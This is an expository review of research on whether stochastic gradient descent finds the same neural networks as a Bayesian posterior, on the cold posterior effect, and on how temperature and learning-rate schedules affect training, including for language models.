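These comparisons use the posterior of an infinitely wide network. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation therefore does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to stay close to the infinite-width limit, and cite evidence that Gaussian processes describe the priors of finite networks well. But the probabilities must also be accurate after conditioning on 10,000 labels, and nobody can check this by sampling the finite network directly. Log loss requires a further approximation, which Mingard and colleagues think may explain why the match was looser for that loss.

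The test also covers only functions common enough to appear in a sample. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed, so the test sets had at most 100 examples. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that SGD follows the posterior across the remaining 10^30 functions.

Some of the agreement may come from the images themselves. Mingard and colleagues found that networks misclassified some images far more often than others, and that errors on different images were roughly independent. Suppose that five of the 100 images each have a 30 per cent chance of being misclassified, and that every network gets the other 95 right. The average error is then 1.5 per cent, and all the probability falls on 32 labellings. Two learning methods that misclassified the same five images at similar rates would produce these labellings with similar frequencies, even if the methods had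 little else in common.

Even an approximation to gradient descent can reproduce SGD's results less completely than the posterior does. The neural tangent kernel approximates gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with extremely small steps. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million samples from it and never saw the functions that SGD found in about a third of its runs. They suspect that the tiny steps explain the difference.

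SGD matched the posterior much less closely when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the digit labels in the training data. The average test error was 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process and 13.4 per cent for SGD. Functions that appeared in both samples still made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior draws, but only 24.3 per cent of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues suggest that noisy labels make the posterior less concentrated on a few functions, so the optimiser's own biases matter more. If so, the close match on correctly labelled digits depends on the task being easy, and may not hold for real data, which often contain wrong labels.

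### Guessing weights until they fit

If the training set is small enough, researchers can sample the posterior without a Gaussian process. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) does this by "guess and check", drawing random weights until a network of ordinary width classifies every training image correctly. Each success is an exact sample from the posterior that includes only perfect fits.

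The number of guesses required limits the method to tiny data sets. A labelling chosen at random fits 32 two-class images with a probability of one in 4.3 billion. Valle Pérez and colleagues' estimate of how often a random network fits 10,000 digits implies about 10^608 guesses. Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. The network could fit the training images perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so good test performance was not inevitable.

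Networks found by guessing weights at random predicted well, about as accurately as SGD-trained networks with the same training loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good solutions occupy more of the weight space than bad ones, which they call the volume hypothesis. For larger training sets they used gradient-free searches, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements, and these also generalised about as well as SGD. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had already reported a similar pattern for 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free ones, all of which did far better than a linear model. These results suggest that gradients are not essential, but they are weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis than the random-guessing results, because a local search, like SGD, follows a path from its starting point. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their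 larger experiments do not directly support the hypothesis.

Comparing networks at equal loss also matters. Doubling every weight in one layer of a ReLU network doubles its outputs, which lowers the log loss without changing any predicted label. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights to a standard size, recalculated the loss, and compared only networks in the same range of loss. They say that without this step SGD would do much better than guessing, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

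### A better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein argue that SGD looked no better than guessing because Chiang and colleagues started it from unusually large weights, each drawn from between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large outputs, so the log loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient is then almost zero too, and training stalls while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes.

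They repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks per method, trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. When the starting weights were reduced to a standard scale, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, because the scale of a layer does not affect the labels a ReLU network assigns.

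These figures compare different loss functions as well as different search methods. Guess and check treats all perfect fits alike, whereas SGD keeps lowering the log loss after it classifies every training image correctly, which moves the boundary away from those images. A Gibbs posterior based on log loss would also favour lower losses, so some of SGD's higher accuracy might come from the loss function. Peleg and Hein's results partly address this. After a single pass through the data, the properly initialised SGD networks had rescaled losses similar to those of the guessed networks, and they were still more accurate within each range of loss.

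In another test, SGD started from guessed networks that already fitted all the training images. Further training still improved the test accuracy of almost every one. Good solutions evidently existed but made up only a small share of the perfect fits, and SGD moved towards them.

### Why a typical fitting network generalises at all

A network that fits 16 images could label the rest in any way, so an accuracy of 83 per cent from 16 images still needs an explanation. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that wide "student" networks, sampled at random from those that fit the training data, generalise if a much narrower "teacher" network could have produced all the labels.

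Their proof puts numbers on the redundancy of unused units. Take a student with one hidden layer, d₀ inputs and d₁ hidden units, whose weights can each take Q values, including zero. To reproduce a teacher with d₁* hidden units, the student can copy the teacher's units and set the outgoing weights of all its other units to zero, which leaves their incoming weights free. This fixes only d₀d₁* + d₁ weights, so a random student computes the teacher's function with a probability p of at least

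Q^−(d₀d₁* + d₁)

With probability at least 1 − δ, a random fitting network has an error rate below ε if the number of training examples exceeds

[log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)]/ε

Suppose the teacher and student networks each have 100 inputs, the teacher has five hidden units, the student has 1,000, and each weight can take four values. The student has 101,000 weights, but only 1,500 of them need to be fixed for it to copy the teacher. About 21,000 examples then guarantee an error rate below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A bound that counted all the student's weights would require 1.4 million examples. Doubling the student's width raises the requirement from 21,000 to about 35,000.

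For real data, nobody knows whether a suitable teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their formula to give the error rate of ResNet50, an image classifier that gets about 25 per cent wrong on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The teacher would have to reproduce the labels with a twentieth of ResNet50's width and about 159,000 weights. They think a network of that size can compute complex functions, but point out that standard training might fail to find such a teacher even if it exists.

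*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the theory to deep networks with continuous weights. An exact copy of the teacher then has zero probability, so they measure the volume of near-copies, which depends on how much small changes to the teacher's weights affect its output. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, their error bound for a student of width W and depth D is wdWD/n, where w and d are the teacher's width and depth and n is the number of examples.

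They also cover wrong labels, which the random network has to fit along with the right ones. When a small fraction of labels is wrong, the bound is roughly that fraction multiplied by W. With 1 per cent of labels wrong, the bound is therefore useless for a network 1,000 units wide, although the Gaussian process in the digit experiment did well with far more noise.

These theorems give an upper bound on the error of a randomly chosen network that fits the training data. They do not describe SGD, so they are equally compatible with SGD matching guess and check and with SGD beating it by 13 points.

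### Width and depth

Changing the architecture is another way to separate its influence from the optimiser's. If a change affects both random fitting networks and trained ones, the effect probably comes from the architecture, but if it affects only the trained ones, it probably comes from the optimiser. Peleg and Hein applied this reasoning to three types of image classifier. Theorists have also proved results about guess and check for matrix factorisation, a simple model they use in place of a neural network.

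| Method and task | Wider | Deeper |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, small image tasks | Better | Same or worse |
| Guess and check, small image tasks | About the same | Worse |
| Guess and check, matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |

In the image experiments, greater width did not change how often a random network fitted the training data, but it helped SGD find solutions with the decision boundary further from the images. Peleg and Hein therefore credit the benefit of width to SGD. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessed networks also improve with width, but Peleg and Hein attribute this to how the weights were rescaled, which makes losses hard to compare across widths. With a different rescaling, guessed networks compared at equal loss got worse with width. Their average accuracy, which can be measured without rescaling, barely changed.

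Greater depth made random networks less likely to fit the data and less accurate when they did. Peleg and Hein suggest that deeper random networks compute more complex functions, but the functions may instead be simpler. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that, in infinitely wide ReLU networks, the bias towards giving nearly every input the same label grows with depth. Such networks would rarely fit a training set that contains both classes. Peleg and Hein expect depth to help both methods when there is enough data.

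Matrix factorisation shows why the results can support the opposite conclusion. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a table by modelling the table as a product of matrices. Suppose a 2 × 2 table has 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 in the first position of its second row. If the table has rank one, meaning its rows are multiples of each other, the missing entry must be 6.

A model of width one multiplies a column of two weights by a row of two weights. It can produce only tables of rank one, so every guess that fits the three known entries gives 6 for the missing one. As the width grows, each entry becomes a sum of many independent random products. In the limit the four entries are independent Gaussian variables, so guess and check learns nothing about the missing entry from the known ones, while gradient descent can still find the pattern. Greater depth helps guess and check, because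 the product of many random matrices is close to rank one.

The wide model fails here because the entries are unrelated under its prior. A wide ReLU network for images has a more useful prior, in which similar images tend to receive similar outputs. This may be why width did not hurt guess and check in the image experiments. The effect of adding width or depth on the posterior therefore depends on whether the change makes the prior suit the task better.

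### How much can each side claim?

In the experiment with 16 digits, guessing labels at random would give an accuracy of about 50 per cent, a random network that fits the training digits reaches 83 per cent, and SGD reaches 96 per cent. About 70 per cent of SGD's improvement over chance is therefore available without SGD, but SGD also removes nearly 80 per cent of the errors that the random network makes. With 10,000 clean digits, the Gaussian process was slightly more accurate than SGD, so none of SGD's accuracy there needs to be attributed to the optimiser, apart from the effect of its settings.

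Mingard and colleagues distinguish why flexible networks generalise at all from how tuning makes them generalise better. The evidence favours the posterior as the main explanation for the first. Randomly sampled networks that fit the training data do far better than chance, and Buzaglo and colleagues provide a mechanism. The optimiser is a strong candidate for explaining the second, especially when data are scarce or labels are noisy.

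Measurements of volume fit this division. Researchers have deliberately trained "poisoned" networks that fit the training data but fail on new examples. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), these solutions occupy much smaller volumes than ordinary ones, which could explain why SGD does not normally find them. The paper adds that earlier work had not compared ordinary solutions with those obtained by training on more correctly labelled data. Those solutions would also fit the small training set and would predict better, so their volumes are needed to test whether volume favours the best solutions or only excludes terrible ones.

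Pakman and colleagues say the experimental results seem contradictory, because random sampling generalised poorly in one set of experiments, while volume estimates made with methods from molecular dynamics supported the volume hypothesis. Differences in the amount of data could explain some of the disagreement. With a small training set, many functions have substantial posterior probability, so there are more functions that the optimiser could reach.

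### Why small experiments may not settle it for large models

Developers increase data and network size together, and the small experiments suggest that these changes have opposite effects. More data brought SGD closer to the Gaussian process, while greater width increased SGD's lead over guess and check. These trends don't show which effect would be larger at the scale of a language model. Language models also usually end training with a loss well above zero, so experiments that keep only perfect fits don't test the relevant posterior. The Gaussian-process approximation is also limited because the hidden layers of the infinitely wide networks it describes don't learn new features from the data.

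Guess and check becomes practical again when it starts from a pretrained model. Gan and Isola turned their noisy copies of language models into a training method. They kept the 50 of several thousand copies that scored best on a task, and chose each answer by a vote among their outputs. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard gradient-based reinforcement learning with the same training compute. The comparison favours the random method in one respect, because it used 50 outputs for each answer while the usual reinforcement-learning baselines used one. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*, a follow-up, avoids voting by training a single model to imitate the group and then repeating the process. With a 7-billion-weight model, it reached 92.9 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, above the gradient-based methods at equal compute.

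This is good evidence that the last stage of training does not depend on gradients. It is weaker evidence that trained networks compute the functions the posterior predicts, because keeping the 50 best of several thousand guesses is a form of optimisation, and models with similar scores can behave differently on other inputs. The method also depends on pretraining by gradient descent, because good solutions are extremely rare around untrained weights.

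## Why do networks predict better when the posterior is made colder?

If the true weights came from the prior, and the network's probabilities describe the labels correctly, no method predicts better on average than Bayes' rule, which averages the predictions of all networks, weighted by the posterior at β = 1. However, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that two ordinary networks predicted much better with β far above 1. The best temperature, T = 1/β, was therefore far below 1, which researchers call the cold posterior effect.

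The guarantee covers the average over the posterior, not a single draw. In Aminian and colleagues' example of estimating a mean, a single draw kept improving as β grew and the posterior became colder, because colder draws are less noisy. This doesn't explain why cooling also improved the average in neural networks.

### The original experiments

Wenzel and colleagues used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, and a CNN-LSTM, a text network, on 20,000 IMDB film reviews. Every weight had a standard normal prior. They sampled using small-batch Langevin dynamics with momentum. They lowered the step size to zero in repeated cycles and saved one network at the end of each, when sampling was most accurate.

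At T = 1, the averaged predictions of 27 image classifiers were correct for 88.2 per cent of the test photographs, while a single network trained by SGD got 92.2 per cent. Cooling below T = 0.1 made the averaged predictions much more accurate, and they still beat SGD at T = 0.0001. The text networks also did worse than SGD at T = 1, with 82.0 per cent. They did best between about T = 0.01 and T = 0.2.

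Wenzel and colleagues then looked for a fault in the sampler. Accurate Langevin dynamics gives the momentum a known distribution, so 99 per cent of the network's variables should fall inside a 99 per cent interval. They measured 98.9 per cent for the image network and 95.4 per cent for the text network. T = 1 was best on artificial data generated from the prior, as the theory requires. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect, and they estimated that averaging infinitely many networks would not remove it either.

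The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a network drawn from it tended to assign the same few classes to every photograph. But cooling the posterior still improved predictions at every prior variance tested, including the much smaller ones that developers use for starting weights. The improvement was also larger in deeper or wider versions of a simple network.

### Two ways to cool a posterior

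Wenzel and colleagues raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T, whereas the Gibbs formula applies β only to the loss. For a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole posterior is the same as setting β = 1/T and multiplying the prior's variance by T, so at T = 0.01 the prior's standard deviation shrinks to a tenth. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that the two methods are practically equivalent if the experimenter also searches over prior variances.

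With a fixed prior, raising β in the Gibbs formula and cooling the whole posterior can have very different effects. In the mouse example, the two versions of policy C that act identically in training keep their four-to-one ratio at every β. If each version were a single setting of the weights, cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.1 would raise that ratio to 4^10, or about a million to one.

### Data augmentation

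Wenzel and colleagues trained their image classifier on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the photographs, a common practice called data augmentation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reran their code with and without it:

| Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| On | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Off | 86.9% | 85.2% |

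Without augmentation, cooling made the predictions worse. Augmentation added less than one point at T = 1 but almost six at T = 0.1.

A likely reason is that the formula counts each photograph once, while its altered copies carry extra information. If the copies made each photograph worth five independent ones, the right β would be 5. Nobody knows the true figure, because copies of one photograph are not independent. Miscounting may not fully explain the effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites work in which the effect persisted even when the researchers built augmentation into the Bayesian model properly.

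Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test, removing both augmentation and batch normalisation, a technique that makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. Cooling then raised accuracy only from 87.1 to 87.8 per cent and left the log loss about the same. They still doubted that augmentation was the cause, because the film-review experiment had not used it.

### A more accurate sampler

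Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on the film reviews. HMC proposes new weights by simulating a particle sliding over the loss landscape. It computes each gradient from the full training set, and an accept-or-reject step corrects the errors caused by moving in finite steps. On CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps on 512 of Google's AI chips. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes of SGD through the data, whereas their SGD network took 500.

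On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures tried, which ranged from 0.03 to 10. Wenzel and colleagues' own sampler, run with its default settings, reached 85.5 per cent accuracy at T = 1, compared with the original 82.0. The original result for text therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of the sampling.

They also used HMC, at T = 1 and without augmentation, to check how closely cheaper methods match the posterior on CIFAR-10:

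| Method | Accuracy | Same label as HMC | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Langevin dynamics with small batches | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |

The 94.0 per cent comes from comparing one HMC run with the average of two others, so it is a realistic ceiling. The SGD ensemble came as close to HMC as small-batch Langevin dynamics did, although nobody designed it to sample from a posterior. But it was more confident than HMC and performed much better on blurred or noisy images.

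Individual HMC samples also fitted the training data less well than SGD networks, and much of HMC's accuracy came from averaging over samples. On MNIST digits with heavy added noise, a single SGD network classified nearly 60 per cent correctly, compared with about 20 per cent for a single HMC sample. At T = 0.001, HMC performed about as well as SGD.

HMC samples the posterior exactly only if it runs for infinitely long. Izmailov and colleagues' runs differed in some weights, although the runs' predictions on ordinary test images mostly matched. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that accuracy differed between runs by up to 8 per cent on some kinds of distorted image, which suggests that each run explored a different region of the posterior. The comparison with SGD is therefore less certain for distorted images than for ordinary ones.

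### Labels that are too clean

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the improvement to the way researchers build image data sets. CIFAR-10's labellers were told to leave out doubtful pictures. Aitchison models this by assuming that a picture enters the data set only if S labellers independently give it the same label. If a network gives that label a probability p, the probability that all S labellers choose it is p^S, so the loss should count S times and β should be about S. For example, if one network gives the label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, a single label favours the first network by a factor of 1.5, and seven matching labels favour it by a factor of 17.

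This model also partly addresses McAlinn and Takanashi's objection that squared label probabilities do not sum to one. With two labellers, the shortfall is the probability that they disagree, in which case the picture is discarded. Exact inference would also have to account for the discarded pictures. A cold posterior leaves them out, so β = S is only approximate.

Aitchison tested the idea on galaxy images that about 50 volunteers each had classified. Cooling cut the test error by about two thirds on images chosen for high agreement, and by about 20 per cent on images chosen at random. Adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels removed the benefit of cooling, and adding more made cooling harmful. Training on about 50 human labels per photograph also almost eliminated the effect, but this is weaker evidence, because it counts the loss on each photograph about 50 times, which is nearly the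 same as cooling.

Contrary to this explanation, Noci and colleagues found no cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers) without data augmentation, although both data sets contain carefully selected images. When they simulated strict selection, using trained networks as the labellers, the effect appeared only if they selected the test images in the same way. Clean labels can evidently produce the effect, but the selection behind these two data sets was apparently not enough to do so.

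### A poor prior

The prior has less influence as data accumulate, so a bad one should do most harm when data are scarce. Noci and colleagues tested this by training on random subsets of SVHN, without augmentation. Cooling had not improved predictions on the full set of about 73,000 images, but it did on the subsets, and it helped most with the fewest images, 4,096. Aitchison's theory, by contrast, predicts the same best temperature at every dataset size. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that cooling does not change predictions when the sample is large enough and some other conditions hold, which fits the SVHN results.

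The problem with the prior is less clear. Noci and colleagues also trained a small network to separate two clusters of points, a task for which a straight line is best. The colder posterior drew simpler boundaries, so they suspect that the prior favours overcomplicated functions. But the image classifiers that Wenzel and colleagues drew at random from the prior were too simple, giving nearly the same answer for every photograph.

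Replacing the Gaussian prior with another simple distribution has had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional very large weights, weakened the effect. In their own experiments on three image data sets without augmentation, four families of prior gave almost the same results as each other at each temperature. They kept each prior's settings fixed and did not test priors designed for a particular architecture, so a better prior might still help.

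The method of approximating the posterior mattered much more. Cheng and colleagues found a strong effect with mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent bell curve to each weight, and a weak one with groups of networks that repel one another during training. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in linear regression, the mean-field method makes predictions too uncertain on average for inputs like the training data, and argues that cooling can correct this. Cooling may therefore improve predictions because the approximation is bad, even if the exact posterior is best at T = 1.

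### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood causes the effect only when the posterior at T = 1 underfits, fitting the data less closely than it should. The formula for estimating the local learning coefficient λ gives a sense of the size of the problem, since it implies that networks drawn from around a solution have an average training loss about λ/(nβ) higher than the solution's. With 50,000 examples and a λ of 5,000, the excess is 0.1 at β = 1 and 0.01 at β = 10. Averaging over many networks can offset some of this excess, but a developer who releases a single draw gets no such reduction.

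The same work shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. One way to construct them is to raise the label probabilities for each training input to the power β, divide them by their sum, and multiply the prior by that sum. When β is above 1, the sum is larger for confident networks than for undecided ones, so the new prior favours networks that are confident about the training inputs, whatever the labels. This prior is sensible for carefully selected photographs but not for noisy data, which may be why label errors reversed the effect in Aitchison's experiment.

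Cooling helps when the posterior underfits, but this doesn't explain why it underfits. For the original image result, data augmentation is the best-supported explanation, because turning it off removed the effect with the same network and sampler. The prior is a better explanation when data are scarce, and approximation error is a better one when the method is mean-field. Noci and colleagues produced the effect with any one of augmentation, label selection or small samples, and they do not expect a single cause or a simple fix.

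### Choosing β for a model of training

The β that best describes the networks SGD produces may differ from the β that gives the best predictions. The MNIST experiment suggests that SGD networks resemble draws from a very cold posterior, although a single temperature may not fit them exactly because SGD's noise is uneven.

The choice of β matters only when policies differ in loss, but then it can have a large effect. In the earlier example of a simple region and a more accurate one, cooling to β = 10 would make the accurate region more probable after about 910 examples instead of 9,100.

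A free β also makes the model easy to fit after the fact. In the mouse example, each of the three policies is the most probable at some value of β, so a researcher could choose β to match whichever policy training produced. To test the model, a researcher would have to estimate β from one set of training runs and use it to predict the results of another.

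## What does changing the temperature during training do?

In the ideal model, cooling takes no time, because a new value of β gives a new posterior. In the mouse example, raising nβ from 0 to 10 to 30 made A, then B, then C the most probable policy. A real training run has to move from one policy to the next in small steps, and the temperature may become too low for it to keep moving before it reaches the next one.

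### More data and more cooling

Doubling the number of examples has the same effect on the posterior as doubling β if every network's average loss stays the same. The average losses usually change, because new examples can separate policies that the old ones could not. Suppose the two versions of policy C act alike in the first thousand training episodes and differently in the next thousand. Adding the new episodes will change their four-to-one ratio, which lowering the temperature on the first thousand cannot do.

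Cooling also makes the weights depend more on chance features of the training data. Baldock and Marzari sampled the weights of a small digit classifier at many temperatures, using training sets of 50, 500 and 5,000 images. At low temperatures the training loss was close to zero, but the test loss was lowest near T = 1 for the two smaller sets and above T = 1 for the largest, which is the opposite of the cold posterior effect. They suggest cooling until the loss on held-out images starts to rise, then going back to the weights with the lowest held-out loss.

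Training time is different from both n and β. In Cullen and colleagues' study of grokking, networks began to generalise long after they had fitted their training data, even though n stayed the same.

### Crossing a barrier

Suppose a network sits in one valley of the loss, and a better valley lies behind a ridge. If we measure loss as the total over all n examples, the temperature T is 1/β. The chance that noise carries the weights over the ridge in one attempt is about exp(−barrier/T), where the barrier is the ridge's height above the current valley. The expected number of attempts therefore grows like exp(barrier/T), so halving the temperature roughly squares it. For a barrier of 10, it rises from about 22,000 at T = 1 to 485 million at T = 0.5.

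This estimate assumes a single route out of the valley. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, point out that escape can be fairly likely when there are very many routes, even if each one is improbable. A thousand equally likely routes would cut the wait at T = 1 from 22,000 steps to about 22. A network with millions of weights may have many routes out of a valley, so the height of one ridge may overstate how isolated a solution is.

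### Simulated annealing

A cold Gibbs distribution concentrates on the best solutions but takes much longer to reach than a warm one, which is more spread out. Simulated annealing starts warm and cools gradually to get the benefits of both. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that lowers the loss, and at temperature T it accepts one that raises the loss by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T).

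In 1984, Geman and Geman published one of the first proofs that gradual cooling can lead the process to a global minimum. Their proof relies on cooling so slowly that the process stays close to the Gibbs distribution for its current temperature. Hajek found a sharper condition in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988). For a schedule of the form T = c/log(1 + t), where t is the number of steps, the probability of being at a global minimum tends to one if and only if c is at least d*. Here d* is the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global, where depth is how far the process must climb to get from that minimum to a global one.

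The condition comes from substituting the schedule into the escape probability exp(−d*/T), which gives about t^(−d*/c) at step t. If c is at least d*, these probabilities sum to infinity over an endless run, so the process keeps getting chances to escape. If c is smaller, the sum is finite and the process can stay stuck for ever.

This schedule is too slow to use. With c = 10, it reaches T = 0.5 after about 485 million steps and T = 0.1 after about 3 × 10^43. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis add that the known bounds on its speed contain constants often larger than the number of possible states, so those bounds don't prove that annealing is faster than checking every state in turn.

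In practice, people often multiply the temperature by a fixed factor slightly below one at each step. With a factor of 0.999, cooling from T = 10 to T = 0.1 takes about 4,600 steps, but the guarantee no longer applies. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review experiments with mixed results. Annealing beat traditional methods by up to about 5 per cent at splitting a graph in two, but it consistently lost to the best specialised method for finding short round trips between cities.

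### Slow and sudden cooling

An example with invented numbers shows what is lost by cooling too fast. A wide valley has 100 times the volume of a narrow one, but the narrow valley is deeper by 5. Leaving the wide valley requires a climb of 10.

| Temperature | Wait to leave the wide valley | Narrow valley's share of the Gibbs distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 150 steps | 11% |
| 1 | about 22,000 steps | 60% |
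| 0.5 | about 485 million steps | 99.5% |

Across many runs at T = 2, the share in each valley soon settles at the value in the first row. If the temperature then drops to almost zero, each run slides to the bottom of the valley it is in, and 89 per cent finish in the wide one. If the runs spent 100,000 steps at T = 1 before the drop, about 60 per cent would finish in the narrow valley. Getting 99.5 per cent into the narrow valley would take hundreds of millions of steps at T = 0.5.

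No single temperature describes the finished runs. Within each valley, they are distributed as if T were almost zero, but the fraction of runs in each valley still reflects the temperature at which they stopped crossing between the two. A Gibbs posterior with β chosen to match the runs' low training loss would put nearly all of them in the wrong valley.

Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, suspect that something similar happens in neural networks. Slow cooling might lead to the deepest minimum even if that minimum is sharp, while sudden drops in temperature might trap the network in a flatter minimum with a higher loss. They offer this as a possible reason developers had come to prefer abrupt schedules, but do not test it.

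### Lower learning rates and larger batches

Because SGD's temperature is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, a developer can lower the temperature by reducing the learning rate or increasing the batch size. Smith and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10. One schedule cut the learning rate fivefold at three points in training, and the other increased the batch size fivefold at the same points. The two training curves were almost identical when plotted against passes through the data. Median test accuracy was 94.3 per cent with the falling learning rate and 94.2 per cent with the growing batches, which needed only 29,000 updates instead of 80,000. The curves also matched for plain SGD and for Adam.

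This is good evidence that cutting the learning rate and enlarging the batches are interchangeable, but not that either works by annealing. Cutting the learning rate fivefold makes each step a fifth as long, while making the batches five times larger means a fifth as many steps per pass through the data. Both changes therefore reduce the noise, and the total downhill movement per pass, by the same factor. The training curves would match whether cooling helped the network find a better minimum or only reduced its fluctuations around one.

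### Schedules for language models

Many developers now train language models with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The learning rate rises over the first steps, stays constant for most of the run, and falls towards zero over roughly the last 10 to 20 per cent. The loss falls slowly during the stable phase and then sharply during the decay.

The main purpose of learning-rate warmup seems to be stability, although it also resembles heating. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* that the curvature in models with 93 and 170 million weights was very high just after training began and then fell quickly. When they shortened the warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stalled. Within a certain range, higher peak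 learning rates needed proportionally longer warmups.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the other two phases by comparing the loss landscape to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights move quickly downstream while bouncing between the hillsides. The bouncing keeps the loss high, which hides this progress. Decaying the learning rate then brings the weights down to the river.

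Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, derive measurable predictions from this picture. As in the earlier one-weight valley, the variance of a weight is proportional to the learning rate η divided by the curvature a. The extra loss is a/2 times the variance, so the curvature cancels and every steep direction adds the same amount of loss, proportional to η. The corresponding result for heat is the equipartition theorem. This equal split requires noise of equal strength in every direction, which real SGD does not have.

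The predicted straight line did appear when Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for 10,000 steps and varied the final learning rate. For the larger final rates, the loss on held-out text followed

loss = 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate

Lowering the learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0001 therefore reduced the loss by about 0.055. But the loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose again below that. Liu and colleagues explain that the learning rate sets how fast the weights move as well as their temperature. After a sudden drop to a new rate η, the excess loss shrinks as exp(−2aηt). With a = 1, it takes 50 steps to fall by a factor of e at η = 0.01, and 5,000 steps at η = 0.0001. If the rate decays too fast, the weights don't have time to descend to the minimum.

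For a single curvature, the fastest way to remove the excess is to halve the learning rate immediately, then lower it roughly as 1/t. Wen and colleagues had used the same formula. With a = 1 and a starting rate of 0.01, a hundredfold reduction takes about 9,800 steps, so training can settle within a valley quickly. Choosing reliably between valleys can take impossibly long. Under simulated annealing's logarithmic schedule with c = 10, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.01 would take about 10^434 steps.

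The length of the learning-rate decay can change which of two training runs finishes with the lower loss. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a run with weight decay to one without. The run with weight decay learned faster but accumulated more noise. It finished with the higher loss when the learning rate fell only over the last 10 per cent of training, but with the lower loss when the learning rate fell over the last 30 per cent.

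Liu and colleagues also predict that the decay should lower the loss by about the same amount however long the stable phase lasts. The evidence conflicts. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a steady improvement of 2.45 per cent, which means the absolute improvement shrinks as the loss falls. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that the improvement tends to grow as training goes on, and is larger in larger models. The simple thermodynamic model doesn't account for this growth.

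### Does the final decay choose a different solution?

Most of the evidence suggests that the final learning-rate decay reduces noise around a solution already found. Wen and colleagues mixed the weights of two GPT-2 checkpoints, saved after 20 and 25 billion tokens (word fragments), in varying proportions. When the learning rate had stayed constant between the checkpoints, the mixtures had a lower loss than either one, as if the two lay on opposite sides of a valley. When it had decayed, the loss fell smoothly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, without the rise that a ridge between them would have caused.

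Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, ran the learning-rate decay several times from the same 210-million-weight model, using different data. Averaging the final weights gave a better model than the individual runs, which suggests that the runs ended in the same valley. The shape of the decay still affected where in the valley they ended. Keeping the learning rate high for longer produced more varied models, while lowering it early produced models that were similar to each other but whose average was further from the best achievable loss. The best schedules were between these two.

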